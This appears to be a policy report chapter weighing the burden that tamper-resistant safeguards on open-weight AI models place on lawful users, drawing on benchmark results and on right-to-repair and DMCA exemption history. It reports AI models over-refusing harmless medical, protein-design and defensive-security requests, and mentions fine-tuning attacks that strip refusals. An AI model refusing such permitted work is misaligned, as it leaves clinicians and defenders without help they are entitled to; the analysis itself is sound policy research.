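The filtering experiments that used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge can also be read as measuring the burden on legitimate users, since a hospital would want to teach a model medicine. Glarou and Jaggi increased resistance twentyfold, which means a hospital would need twenty times as much data. The total is still modest. Assuming 500 tokens per clinical note, the 2.09 million tokens needed are about 4,000 notes, which a large hospital writes within days. This is only a rough guide, because clinical notes differ from medical articles and the models were small.

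Developers cannot build a lock that opens only for people with good intentions, but a lock can still hinder attackers more than legitimate users. A clinician wants to recognise an infection, not cause one, so a sufficiently narrow safeguard might withhold more from an attacker. Even if both lose the same capability, the legitimate user may find it easier to replace, since a virology group already has the papers that an attacker would have to collect. The developer can also act outside the training process and give the virologist an unlocked model.

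### What locks have cost in tests

The gradient-sealing experiments come closest to directly measuring how much a lock hinders adaptation. The researchers fine-tuned a locked and an unlocked copy of each of three small models on economics texts, then tested them on school-level economics questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Locked copy, before and after | Unlocked copy, before and after | Adaptation cost |
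|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.5 → 44.6 | 44.7 → 45.0 | 0.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.9 → 63.6 | 62.7 → 63.8 | 0.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 66.0 → 64.1 | 65.2 → 64.4 | 0.3 points |

The lock did very little harm here, and with one training run per copy, it may have done none. Fine-tuning made the Qwen model worse with or without the lock, so the lock was not its main problem. But economics is far from anything the lock protected, so this experiment tested an adaptation that the lock would not be expected to affect. The lock was also fairly weak. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on the forbidden material, the locked copy's score for reproducing that material rose from 3.4% to 5.4%, not far below the 6.0% at which the unlocked copy had started. A lock that only weakly resists training on forbidden material can easily have little effect on other training. A more informative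 experiment would make the same comparison on a neighbouring subject, such as clinical microbiology with a lock on dangerous pathogens.

Tamirisa and colleagues also tested TAR by fine-tuning their biology-locked model on economics. Its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the hazardous biology questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This supports their conclusion that TAR is compatible with harmless fine-tuning, but they did not fine-tune an unlocked copy for comparison, so we don't know how much more the model would have gained without the lock. TAR had already lowered accuracy on general questions by an average of 10.6 points across the three locked subjects, and some of the 5 points gained in economics may be a recovery of that lost accuracy.

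Much of that loss bought very little protection. In the training objective, λ₁ sets how much weight resistance gets. This is what happened to the biology-locked model at two settings, again in percentages of correct answers:

| Setting | General questions | Hazardous biology after attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3 | 70.5 |
| TAR, λ₁ = 1 | 62.5 | 39.9 |
| TAR, λ₁ = 4 | 54.7 | 35.2 |

The lighter setting lowered general ability by 4.8 points and the hazardous score by 30.6. The heavier setting lowered general ability by another 7.8 points, but the hazardous score by only 4.7 more. A developer that considers lawful users would need a strong reason to choose the heavier setting.

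Some defences are not worth using. Two of those tested in TamperBench, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the general-ability score of Llama models from around 0.4 to below 0.1 and still did not prevent misuse. Poor settings account for part of the damage from defences. Tuning two others, Booster and a version of TAR, for each model reduced the loss of general ability in five of six cases.

When developers have withheld biological data, the effort needed to restore it has depended on the type of model. Protein researchers may need as little as the $80 that Maiwald and colleagues spent. A laboratory with a filtered language model would have to prepare a large body of text, and even then could not count on full recovery.

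### Refusals of lawful requests

Over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, gives lawful users a reason to adapt the model. It doesn't measure how much a lock would burden them, because most of the evidence concerns hosted models and fine-tuning still removes refusals from open-weight ones. It does show which harmless requests models refuse when developers try to prevent misuse. If tamper resistance improves, those mistaken refusals will be as hard to remove as the intended ones.

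In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, and three other models on eight sets of questions. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, while none of the others refused more than 0.4%. The refused questions weren't especially hard. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, mostly by refusing, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly. The part of the examination that covers basic science accounted for 92% of its refusals.

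It did far worse on rare diseases, refusing 1,115 of 1,122 requests to suggest likely diagnoses from a list of symptoms. To test whether the clinical role described in the prompt was to blame, the researchers repeated the refused cases with a neutral prompt, and the model refused 1,011 of them again. Many of the refusals involved inherited metabolic diseases of childhood, such as phenylketonuria, and it is hard to see what an attacker would do with those diagnoses. The replies to the original prompt were empty, which suggests that a filter stopped the requests before the model produced anything. A hospital holding the weights could have left out such a filter.

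Other medical tests have found almost no refusals. *HealMed* (2026) reports on four hosted models, with 400 open-ended answers per model in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never did. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers, and even potentially hazardous questions triggered none. Over-refusal in medicine therefore looks like a fault of particular products at particular times rather than an inevitable result of safety training.

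Counting refusals can miss subtler failures. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) examines models that check treatment recommendations for tumour boards, the panels of specialists who discuss cancer cases. A model can respond every time and still dismiss a recommendation that deserved a specialist's attention. The paper calls this clinical over-refusal, but also uses the term when a model approves such a recommendation without the necessary caveats, so the measure combines excessive and insufficient caution.

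Biology research groups increasingly have a language model run a chain of specialised tools, and a refusal at any step stops the whole chain. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target, which is a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, or one from a tightly controlled organism or toxin. Across 19 models given the same prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

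The models that refused most were not the best at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's J, essentially the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions did, and was no better at catching risky prompts. Even a model with a high J can still hinder lawful users. One of the riskiest prompts asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which is also how someone might begin work on an antidote.

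*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) describes the same weakness in systems that carry out biology tasks. These systems refused a significant share of routine work and missed many threats concealed by the testers. The paper attributes this to safeguards that react to the wording of a request and overlook the underlying biology. *BioTIER* (2026) is more encouraging. It covers 52 models and concludes that a model can refuse more of the dangerous topics without refusing more ordinary biology. Most of the models answered the large majority of harmless questions. Safeguards that work by keyword do force a trade-off between blocking threats and allowing routine work, but better safeguards can reduce it.

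Security defenders have a harder time because they have to talk about attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 lawful prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them. No model refused to help read logs.

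The models refused students more often when their prompts mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team. They refused 21.8% of those prompts and 11.6% of the rest. The sensitivity of the tasks does not fully explain the gap, because when the researchers removed the statements about authorisation and kept the tasks, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be authorised, and the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign. Newer models may behave differently. The one open-weight model in the experiment refused least, at 6.6%, and a security team could have fine-tuned even those refusals away. A lock that worked would prevent the team from doing so, while attackers could switch to an unlocked model.

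### Doing without fine-tuning, and the benefits of a lock

Lawful users can sometimes get what they need from a locked model without changing it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use text in their prompts, so a laboratory could connect such a model to its own library. But this depends on which other safeguards the developer adds. When O'Brien and colleagues added the safeguard that disrupts the processing of harmful text, the models were less likely to answer correctly, even when the prompt contained the answer. This prevents attackers from using the model to interpret a dangerous paper, but may also prevent a virologist from using it with her own papers.

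A lock can also benefit many users by keeping harmless fine-tuning from weakening refusals. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data and searched for the settings that weakened its refusals most. The model then averaged 0.35 on their harmfulness scale, compared with 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. A hospital that lets patients use its fine-tuned model could spend less on retesting if the model's refusals were tamper-resistant. In the gradient-sealing experiments, the locked Qwen model kept an advantage over its unlocked copy when the researchers fine-tuned both on economics and then attacked them.

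The burden is very uneven. Most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in the locked subject, and a well-made lock hinders them little and may even help them. The loss falls heavily on a small number of toxicologists, virologists, malware analysts and safety researchers, and an average over all users would barely reflect it.

### Who counts as legitimate

Legitimate adaptation requires a lawful purpose and a good reason. A university hospital can easily show that it has both, but other people who have them may be unable to show either one.

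An unaffiliated researcher might strip the refusals from an open-weight model at home to check whether a published defence works. The purpose is lawful, and Hossain and colleagues had the same one. But the researcher has no ethics board to review the plan, no employer that would suffer if something went wrong, and perhaps no secure place to keep the unlocked model. Affiliation is a rough substitute for these checks. A developer that requires it will turn away some careful people and admit some careless ones. That may be tolerable for a model that could help people make a weapon, but it makes little sense for a small, weak model whose leak would do hardly any harm. The standard of proof should therefore depend on what the change unlocks.

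Suppose a clinic in a country without a medical regulator wants to train a model to recognise local infections. The project is legal only because no law covers it, which is weak evidence that it is safe. But if the developer asks for a regulator's approval, the clinic can't supply it, however great the need. Language may add to the disadvantage. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused no questions in English or German but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Those rates are low and unrelated to tamper resistance, but they suggest that a safeguard can work less well for people its developer knows less about. A fairer test would accept other evidence, such as the clinicians' professional registration or the word of a partner hospital.

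The penetration tester without a client is the hardest case. Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. That permission makes the work lawful, but a tester between clients, building tools and practising on her own machines, has no client to give it yet. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging requests by their technical content rather than the user's stated purpose. In their scheme, scanning private code for common vulnerabilities contributes minimally to an attack. Writing a program to exploit the vulnerabilities contributes meaningfully, and finding targets on the internet and running the program against them is close to a complete attack. A tester without a client has good reason to scan code and write exploits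 on her own machines, but she has no right to find targets on the internet and attack them.

But this scheme sorts individual requests, and an unlocked model will carry out all of them. The developer also cannot settle the matter by asking what the tester intends. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused one request and complied with another for identical actions, purely because the opening words differed. Lying about one's purpose is easy, and in experiments by Campbell and colleagues, telling the truth made refusal more likely. The developer would have to check the tester's identity and record instead, as verified-access programmes try to do. Even then, a client's permission covers one set of systems for a limited time, and the tester still has the unlocked model when the job is over.

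## When makers say a lock is for safety: the record of repair disputes

A developer that refuses to unlock a model for a virologist or a penetration tester will usually say the lock protects the public. Manufacturers of tractors, medical devices and wireless routers have given the same reason for years, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about when it is valid.

### Telling safety from revenue

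A safety lock stops people from doing something that could hurt them or others. A microwave oven will not run with its door open, for example, because the radiation could burn someone. A revenue lock protects the maker's income, like a chip that makes a printer reject other companies' ink. Many locks do both. A phone that rejects unapproved batteries may prevent a few fires, and it also increases sales of the maker's own batteries.

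Motives are hard to prove, and a company can have several. It is easier to examine what the lock does, using four tests:

1. Is there evidence of the danger? Accident reports, measurements and prosecutions count for more than a story about what could go wrong.
2. Does the lock cover only the dangerous function, or does it also stop harmless work?
3. May the maker's own paying technicians pass it? If so, the maker does not think the work is too dangerous to do at all.
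4. Would a narrower lock prevent the same harm?

None of these tests settles the matter alone. A new or rare danger may have left no evidence yet, and a lock that works prevents the accidents that would have justified it. A maker may also have good reason to trust its own technicians, if they have training and insurance that others lack. That reason is much weaker if the maker won't sell the training to anyone else. Asking whether a narrower lock would be enough is probably the most useful test, because it doesn't depend on the maker's motive. Even a maker that cares only about safety gains nothing from locking harmless functions, except perhaps a simpler design.

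### Tractors and the Clean Air Act

Many modern diesel tractors clean their exhaust by selective catalytic reduction. The system sprays a fluid into the exhaust, and a catalyst uses it to turn nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, into nitrogen and water. If a sensor reports a fault, the engine's software cuts the power and may eventually leave the tractor barely able to move. Even after someone fixes the fault, the tractor may need a software command to restore full power.

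This lock addresses a real danger. Some owners of diesel vehicles permanently remove the emission controls to gain power or save on maintenance, which the Clean Air Act prohibits as tampering. In 2020, enforcement staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that owners had done this to more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about a decade. That figure is for road vehicles, but a tractor's engine pollutes in the same way.

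In 2015 the Copyright Office considered exemptions that would let people break the locks on vehicle software in order to repair, modify or study it. The EPA objected. Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM* quotes the agency's warning that the exemptions would "slow or reverse gains made under the Clean Air Act" and make the ban on tampering harder to enforce. One practical argument for this position is that software locks work without inspections, while the EPA can prosecute a company that sells tampering equipment but cannot inspect every garage and farmyard.

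That September the EPA accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to run cleanly only during emissions tests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had asked for the exemptions, replied that the anti-circumvention law had shielded Volkswagen's code from outside investigators. Herron (2015) remarked in *EPA opposed DMCA exemption which could enable research of Dieselgate-like software problems* that the manufacturer, not a third party, had subverted the emission controls. EFF's argument needs some qualification, because researchers first exposed the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on the road, without needing the code. Access to the code might still have explained the cause sooner.

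In October 2015, the Librarian of Congress granted a copyright exemption for repair and lawful modification, but tampering remained illegal under the Clean Air Act. CollisionWeek reported in *Final Rule on Automotive Software Copyright Protection Exemption Excludes Repair Industry* (2015) that the exemption covered owners but not third parties. An owner who lacked the skill to get past the lock could not rely on the exemption to hire an independent mechanic to do it.

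Manufacturers continued to cite the Clean Air Act as a reason to withhold repair tools. Some repairs require a mechanic to switch off the emission controls temporarily, and a company that supplied the means to do so might be helping someone tamper with them. A tool that restores power after a repair could also restore it when no repair has been made. Western Ag Network's *EPA Guidance Allows Farmers, Independent Shops to Repair Equipment Emissions* (2026) says equipment companies gave this reading of the Act as their reason for keeping farmers and independent shops from emissions repairs.

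The EPA rejected that reading twice. In August 2023 it wrote to the National Farmers Union that the Act did not prevent independent repair. On 2 February 2026 it issued more detailed guidance, which Farm Policy News summarised in *EPA Affirms Farmers' Right to Repair Equipment* (2026). Under the guidance, people may temporarily take a machine out of its certified configuration when maintenance or repair requires it, but they must return it to compliance afterwards. Dairy Producer's *EPA Clarifies Right to Repair for Farm and Nonroad Diesel Equipment* adds that Deere itself had asked the agency in June 2025 to confirm that such overrides were allowed.

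The 2026 guidance seems to have changed very little in law. Farm Equipment's *EPA Issues Guidance on Self-Repair of Nonroad Engines* (2026) quotes Associated Equipment Distributors, a trade group, which initially read the guidance as one that "doesn't change current practice or law". If so, the Act had allowed these repairs all along, and manufacturers never needed to withhold the tools to comply with it. The Act goes further for cars and trucks. Manufacturers must provide "any and all information" needed to diagnose and repair their emission controls, according to the EPA's web page on repair.

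The EPA's statements conflict less than they appear to. In 2015 it defended locks that blocked every kind of change, including permanent ones, while in 2023 and 2026 it discussed temporary changes made during a repair. Its mistake was to support locks that blocked temporary changes too, even though the law on tampering already distinguished between the two.

### What Deere's lock covered

Emissions were only part of the dispute over Deere's dealer-only repair software. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that no other software could carry out every electronic repair on Deere's equipment, and that farmers therefore had to pay a dealer for many repairs and wait for an appointment. In its amended complaint (2025), the FTC stressed that delays matter most at planting and harvest.

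As evidence of motive, the complaint also cited internal documents in which Deere treated repair restrictions as a way to grow its parts business, according to *FTC Settles Right-to-Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* (2026), a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The plaintiffs chose those documents, and the case settled before a trial could test them. Deere denied that the way it distributed its tools was anticompetitive. It also argued, as Raza reported, that it could not monopolise repair services because it does not directly provide them. In June 2025 Judge Iain Johnston refused to decide the case in Deere's favour on the written pleadings alone, so the lawsuit continued without a ruling on who was right.

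The July settlement shows what a narrower lock could look like. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois, requires the tools Deere offers to be equivalent to those its dealers have. Owners and independent shops will be able to reset electronic locks and clear an emissions shutdown, but only for repair. They can also calibrate equipment to factory specifications. Users log in with credentials, and Deere may require a shop to have the owner's consent. This part of the order does not require Deere to break any other law, so the ban on tampering still applies.

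Much of the order is meant to stop Deere from restoring the old lock by other means. Ferguson (2026), the FTC's chairman, explains in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that prices must take account of what farmers and independent shops can afford, since Deere could otherwise make the tools available in name only. When Deere gives a new repair tool to more than half of its US dealer locations, it must generally offer it to everyone else too. Deere has until the end of 2026 to supply the remaining functions, and must report on its compliance for ten years. The one gap is that some functions for engines made by an unnamed supplier must wait for that supplier's approval.

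Deere neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and agreed to comply even before the judge approved the order. The farmers' own class action is further from being resolved. Deere agreed in April 2026 to pay $99 million to settle it, and Deere & Company (2026) said there was "no finding of wrongdoing". The court gave preliminary approval on 18 May, as DTN reported in *Deere Planned Settlement Clears Hurdle* (2026). The deadline for objections was 4 December, and Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the date of the hearing on whether the settlement is fair.

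Farm groups are unimpressed by the money. Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026) puts legal fees and expenses at up to $51 million and the class at more than 200,000 members. If the court grants those fees and expenses in full and every member claims, the average payment would be less than $240. Farm Action also objects that the payments depend on hours of dealer labour and ignore what farmers paid for parts, even though farmers who stay in the class also give up their claims over parts. The settlement includes promises about repair tools, but in 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* the reporter considers them weakly enforceable and prefers the FTC's order.

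Part of Deere's lock addressed a real danger. Reprogramming an engine controller can increase pollution, so a manufacturer has reason to be careful about who does it. But Deere also had to agree to open a database of known faults and their solutions, and searching that can't cause pollution. Its dealers could already do all the work that the lock prevented farmers from doing. No court ruled on whether safety or clean air justified these restrictions, because both cases were about competition and ended in settlements.

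### Medical devices and missing evidence

A badly repaired medical device endangers patients, who have no say in who repairs it. An infusion pump can deliver too much of a drug, and a ventilator may fail while someone depends on it. Manufacturers, hospitals' own engineers and independent companies all service these devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds manufacturers to detailed quality rules but has generally not enforced such rules against those who only service devices.

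Manufacturers put their case at an FDA workshop in October 2016. Their representatives described untrained repairers, parts of unknown origin and machines so altered that they were hard to upgrade later. Independent companies had no duty to report accidents, so harm from bad repairs could go unnoticed. In *Third Party Servicing Q and A* (Tremble, 2018), prepared for legislators in Vermont, the industry denied that it merely wanted to keep control and asked for independent servicers to register with the FDA and report data to the agency.

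Independent servicers replied that manufacturers had caused some of the problems the manufacturers complained about. They described high fees for training, limits on who could attend, and a lack of affordable access to manuals, parts and service software. Hospital engineers reported that manufacturers had refused them manuals and training. If the danger comes from poorly trained repairers, withholding training increases it. The manufacturers' proposals were also less restrictive than a lock, because a servicer who registered and reported accidents could still have the manual.

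Congress ordered the FDA to investigate, and the agency published its *Report on the Quality, Safety, and Effectiveness of Servicing of Medical Devices* in 2018. The FDA searched reports of device problems going back to 1992 and found 4,301 that mentioned a repair by a third party, including reports of 40 deaths and 294 serious injuries. Only three of the deaths had enough information to conclude that servicing had caused or contributed to them. Two of those three were of service engineers working on scanners, and the third occurred after a rail for lifting patients was reinstalled incorrectly.

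These numbers don't show whether independent repair is safe or dangerous. The FDA could not establish what had happened in most of the serious cases, and it acknowledges that people underreport accidents and keep poor service records. Manufacturers filed 4,240 of the 4,301 reports, and they have an interest in blaming someone else's repair. Some of the imbalance is to be expected, though, because manufacturers have a legal duty to report and independent servicers don't. The search also left out repairs by manufacturers and hospitals, so its results can't be used to compare them with independent repairs.

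The FDA also counted 40 complaints about inadequate servicing since 2009. Of these, 29 were about manufacturers and 10 about independent companies. Some of the complaints about manufacturers concerned fees or a refusal to supply manuals and parts, so the counts are weak evidence about workmanship. The FDA screened 502 published articles and found only one that attempted to address the question, without enough detail to answer it.

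It concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to say whether there was a widespread problem that would justify new rules. It added that many manufacturers and third parties did good work, and that the US health system could not function properly without independent repair. ECRI Institute (2018), a health research organisation that had supplied one of the analyses, searched more than two million device reports, found 86 relevant ones, and called its research "conclusive". That is too strong, because a search of incomplete reports can't find accidents that nobody recorded. AdvaMed, the manufacturers' association, disagreed with the FDA "in key respects" in its *Comments on FDA Report on the Quality, Safety and Effectiveness of Servicing*.

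The report's most useful contribution may be its distinction between servicing, which returns a device to its original specifications, and remanufacturing, which significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use. The FDA regulates remanufacturers as manufacturers. It found that most of the comments, complaints and accident reports that blamed bad servicing were actually about remanufacturing, although this was true of only 28 of the 68 complaints. In one case, the camera of a remanufactured imaging system that lacked FDA clearance fell on a patient and killed them.

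Manufacturers have a better argument for locks when they cite cybersecurity. A repairer often needs privileged access to a device's software, and an intruder with the same access could change how the device treats a patient. The FDA recommends measures against this, such as checking users' identity and accepting only authenticated software updates. It also points out that servicers can improve security by making sure the latest updates are installed. A hospital that cannot access the software on its own machines may be unable to install those updates.

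Three years later the FTC examined manufacturers' justifications across many products in a report to Congress called *Nixing the Fix* (2021). Manufacturers had argued that damaged phone batteries can catch fire and that independent repairers might misuse customers' data. The FTC accepted that batteries are hazardous, but manufacturers had not supplied facts showing that their authorised repairers were more careful than others. Overall, it found "scant evidence" for the manufacturers' justifications.

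The FDA and the FTC faced similar gaps in the evidence. The FDA would not impose new burdens on repairers without proof of harm, while the FTC thought manufacturers should have to justify the restrictions they had already imposed. Both approaches favour repair when nobody has good data. That is reasonable for scanners and phones, where an error usually harms one person or a few, and where accidents would eventually show up if anyone kept proper records. Since then, the Librarian of Congress has granted a copyright exemption for repairing medical devices, which manufacturers challenged in court.

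### Routers that interfered with radar

Wireless routers that transmit in the 5 GHz band can share channels with weather radar. Some airports use this radar to warn pilots of sudden wind changes that can bring down an aircraft near the ground. US rules require routers on those channels to check for radar and switch channels if they detect it. By 2009, US authorities had traced interference with airport radar to wireless equipment, some of it operated by internet providers without working radar detection. The safety case for locking routers therefore had evidence that few other safety locks could match.

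The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tightened its rules in 2014. From June 2015, manufacturers seeking approval for new 5 GHz devices had to show that users couldn't change the software in a way that took the radio outside its approved limits. That requirement was narrow, but in its March 2015 guidance the FCC also asked manufacturers how they prevented people from installing other firmware, the software built into a device. It gave DD-WRT, a popular replacement firmware for home routers, as an example.

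People who install such firmware may want extra features, or security fixes for a router that its manufacturer no longer updates, and most have no wish to interfere with radar. In October 2015, about 260 engineers and researchers, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, urged the FCC to change its approach. They argued that insecure and outdated router software was itself a danger, and proposed that manufacturers publish their code and keep it updated.

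The FCC revised the guidance in November and explained that it objected only to changes that took the radio out of compliance. But on many routers the radio controls and the rest of the software came in one package, so the cheapest way to protect the radio was still to lock the whole package. TP-Link, a large manufacturer, did this on its US models and cited the FCC's rules.

In August 2016 the FCC and TP-Link reached a settlement over a different problem. TP-Link's own software had let US customers choose another country's settings, which allowed some routers to exceed US power limits in the 2.4 GHz band. The lock, meanwhile, had blocked harmless software from outside the company. TP-Link paid $200,000 and agreed to look for ways to let customers install other firmware on its 5 GHz routers while keeping the radio within the rules.

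Linksys, a competitor, had already found a narrower solution for some of its routers. It kept the radio limits in a separate part of the memory, so owners could replace the rest of the software without changing them. TP-Link had no dealers who charged for getting past its lock, and there is little sign that it was protecting revenue. It seems to have locked too much because a complete lock took less engineering work than Linksys's approach and the FCC's guidance had seemed to call for one.

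### Exceptions in state repair laws

State legislators have had to write down where repair ends and danger begins. Their laws differ in how closely the exceptions match a danger.

Some repair laws exclude entire kinds of product. New York's Digital Fair Repair Act, signed in December 2022, requires makers of many electronic devices to supply parts, tools and manuals, but leaves out medical devices, vehicles and farm equipment. Minnesota's 2023 law has similar exclusions. Manufacturers can defend these exclusions by arguing that federal agencies already regulate such products, as Tremble did in Vermont. But a blanket exclusion treats a hospital bed's motor like a ventilator's pressure control. Some exclusions also have little to do with physical safety. Minnesota leaves out video game consoles, for example, whose makers worry mainly about piracy.

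Colorado's 2023 law on farm equipment took a different approach. Manufacturers must provide what farmers need for repairs, but the law does not authorise anyone to disable a safety warning permanently or to put a machine permanently out of compliance with emissions rules. The exception covers only those acts and leaves the rest of the tractor open to repair. But it depends on enforcement, because a farmer with full repair tools may be physically able to do what the law forbids.

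New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, cited safety and security when she insisted on changes to the state's repair bill before signing it. Under those changes, manufacturers may supply a complete assembly instead of a single part if incorrect installation would increase the risk of injury, and they don't have to hand over passwords or codes that override security features. The rule on assemblies is sensible for a battery that could catch fire, but it can also make a small repair so expensive that the owner buys a new device. The rule on passwords protects people whose phones have been stolen, but it can also prevent an honest refurbisher from reusing a phone whose previous owner forgot to unlock it.

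In 2024 Oregon passed a law on parts pairing, in which a device's software recognises individual parts and may restrict one that the manufacturer has not approved. The law prohibited manufacturers from using pairing to stop a replacement part from working properly in the products it covers. Apple opposed the bill. Its best argument was that a malicious replacement for a fingerprint or face sensor might give someone else access to the phone. That is a good reason to check a sensor, but a much weaker one for restricting a screen or a battery. About two weeks after the governor signed the bill, Apple announced that owners of some newer iPhones would be able to use second-hand Apple parts with full function. It did not extend this to parts made by other companies.

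Massachusetts had the most serious dispute over security. In 2020 its voters approved a law that gives car owners and independent garages access to the data that cars transmit wirelessly. Carmakers sued, and in June 2023 the federal road-safety regulator told them not to comply. It feared that an open remote connection would let a hacker take control of the steering or brakes of many cars at once. Researchers had already shown that they could control a car remotely. Two months later the regulator agreed that carmakers could provide the data through a short-range connection such as Bluetooth, which works only near the car. This would give mechanics the data they need without letting a distant attacker reach thousands of cars.

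### Why locks go further than the danger

Profit only partly explains why some locks restrict more than safety requires. Deere's lock brought work to its dealers, and the internal documents suggest the company valued this. TP-Link was saving on engineering. Farm equipment manufacturers could also cite a legal risk, although the EPA thought they had misread the law. A regulator that asks only about motive would miss locks that are too broad because nobody bothered to narrow them.

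When a lock restricted more than safety required, the people it burdened were usually not the ones who designed it, which may be why narrower versions arrived so late. Deere agreed to open its tools after lawsuits from farmers, the FTC and five states. The short-range solution in Massachusetts came nearly three years after the vote. Neither change required a scientific breakthrough, only someone with the authority to ask exactly which function was dangerous and to keep asking when first told that the whole machine was.

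People go to court or to their legislators over locks that annoy them, so these disputes are not a fair sample of all safety locks. Few people, for example, have campaigned against the lock that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. We therefore can't use the record to estimate how often safety claims are false. It does support the more modest rule that even a maker with real evidence of danger should have to show why its lock needs to block as much as it does.

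Most of these disputes also concerned restoring a product to its original condition. Permission to repair a tractor does not cover redesigning its engine, and the FDA expects much more from a company that remanufactures a scanner than from one that services it. Fine-tuning changes what a model does, so it is more like remanufacturing than repair.

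## How anti-circumvention law grants exemptions

Farmers, hospitals and router owners took their complaints to whichever agency, court or legislature would hear them, but United States copyright law has a more orderly process. Roughly every three years since 2000, people who want to break a digital lock for a lawful purpose have been able to ask the government for permission, and the companies that rely on the lock have been able to object. Anyone may take part, and the government publishes the timetable and gives reasons for its decision. However, it can only permit people to break a lock, not let anyone sell them the means of breaking it, and many of them couldn't do it on their own.

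### Breaking the lock and supplying the tools

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), to protect films, music and software from easy digital copying. The section forbids both circumvention and making, importing, selling or otherwise supplying tools or services for it. A tool or service is banned if its main purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. A similar rule covers tools that defeat copy controls, which let people open a work but not copy it.

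A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each tool, without proving any loss. Someone who breaks the law wilfully and for profit commits a crime and faces up to five years in prison for a first offence. A farmer who breaks the lock on one tractor therefore risks much less than a company that sells thousands of copies of a program that breaks such locks.

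Some exceptions are permanent because Congress wrote them into the statute. One lets researchers break encryption that protects copyrighted works to study the encryption's flaws. The researcher must have obtained her copy lawfully, must need to break the encryption for her research, and must not infringe copyright or break another law. She must also make a good-faith effort to get permission first, though she can go ahead if the owner refuses. Whether she qualifies depends partly on her training or employment in the field, how she shared her findings, and whether she told the copyright owner about them. Another lets people look for and correct security flaws in a computer with permission from its owner or operator.

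Both of these exceptions cover tools. An encryption researcher may build a tool for breaking a lock and give it to a colleague who is working with her or checking her results. Security testers may also make and distribute tools if their sole purpose is testing that the exception allows. Congress evidently saw that researchers would need tools, but it did not let the Librarian of Congress extend the temporary exemptions to them, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current proceeding, points out.

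This can leave an exemption with little practical effect. Suppose the Librarian lets hospitals break the locks on their own scanners. A hospital engineer may then use a program that does this, but if she can't write one herself, she may be unable to buy it, because a company that sold it would still be supplying a tool for circumvention. Read literally, the ban on making tools could even cover a program she wrote for her own use, though the phrase "or otherwise traffic in" suggests that Congress meant tools that people pass on to others. An independent company that offers to break the locks for the hospital may also be selling a forbidden service.

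The government has partly fixed this problem. The 2015 exemption for vehicles left out hired mechanics, but in 2018 the Librarian dropped the requirement that owners do the work themselves. This change protects a mechanic from the ban on breaking locks, but not from the ban on selling that service. Congress went further for mobile phones in 2014, when it passed a law letting owners have someone else unlock a phone for use on another network.

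An exemption can be useful even without a matching one for tools. For example, one exemption covers 3D printers that reject other companies' printing materials. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the person who asked to renew it in 2024 reported that more such materials had come onto the market because makers and users no longer feared section 1201. He was arguing for his own exemption, but the claim is plausible, since the lock on a printer is often simple to get past. People have also openly shared tools for removing smartphone restrictions for years, despite the statute's limits on supplying them. Exemptions most help people who can write their own tools or have little to fear from a lawsuit, and a hospital may have neither advantage.

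### From petition to rule

The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, runs the triennial rulemaking, which starts with petitions. A petition for a new exemption can be short. On the Office's form, petitioners state which works people need to access, on what devices, for what purpose, who the users are and what blocks their access. They don't have to draft the legal wording. The Office then groups similar petitions into classes and publishes a notice inviting comments.

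Written comments come in three rounds. Supporters of an exemption first present their whole case, with evidence. Opponents then present theirs. In the third round, supporters answer the opponents but may not raise anything new. People who take no side may contribute information in the first and third rounds. The Office then holds hearings on whatever is still unclear and may send participants written questions.

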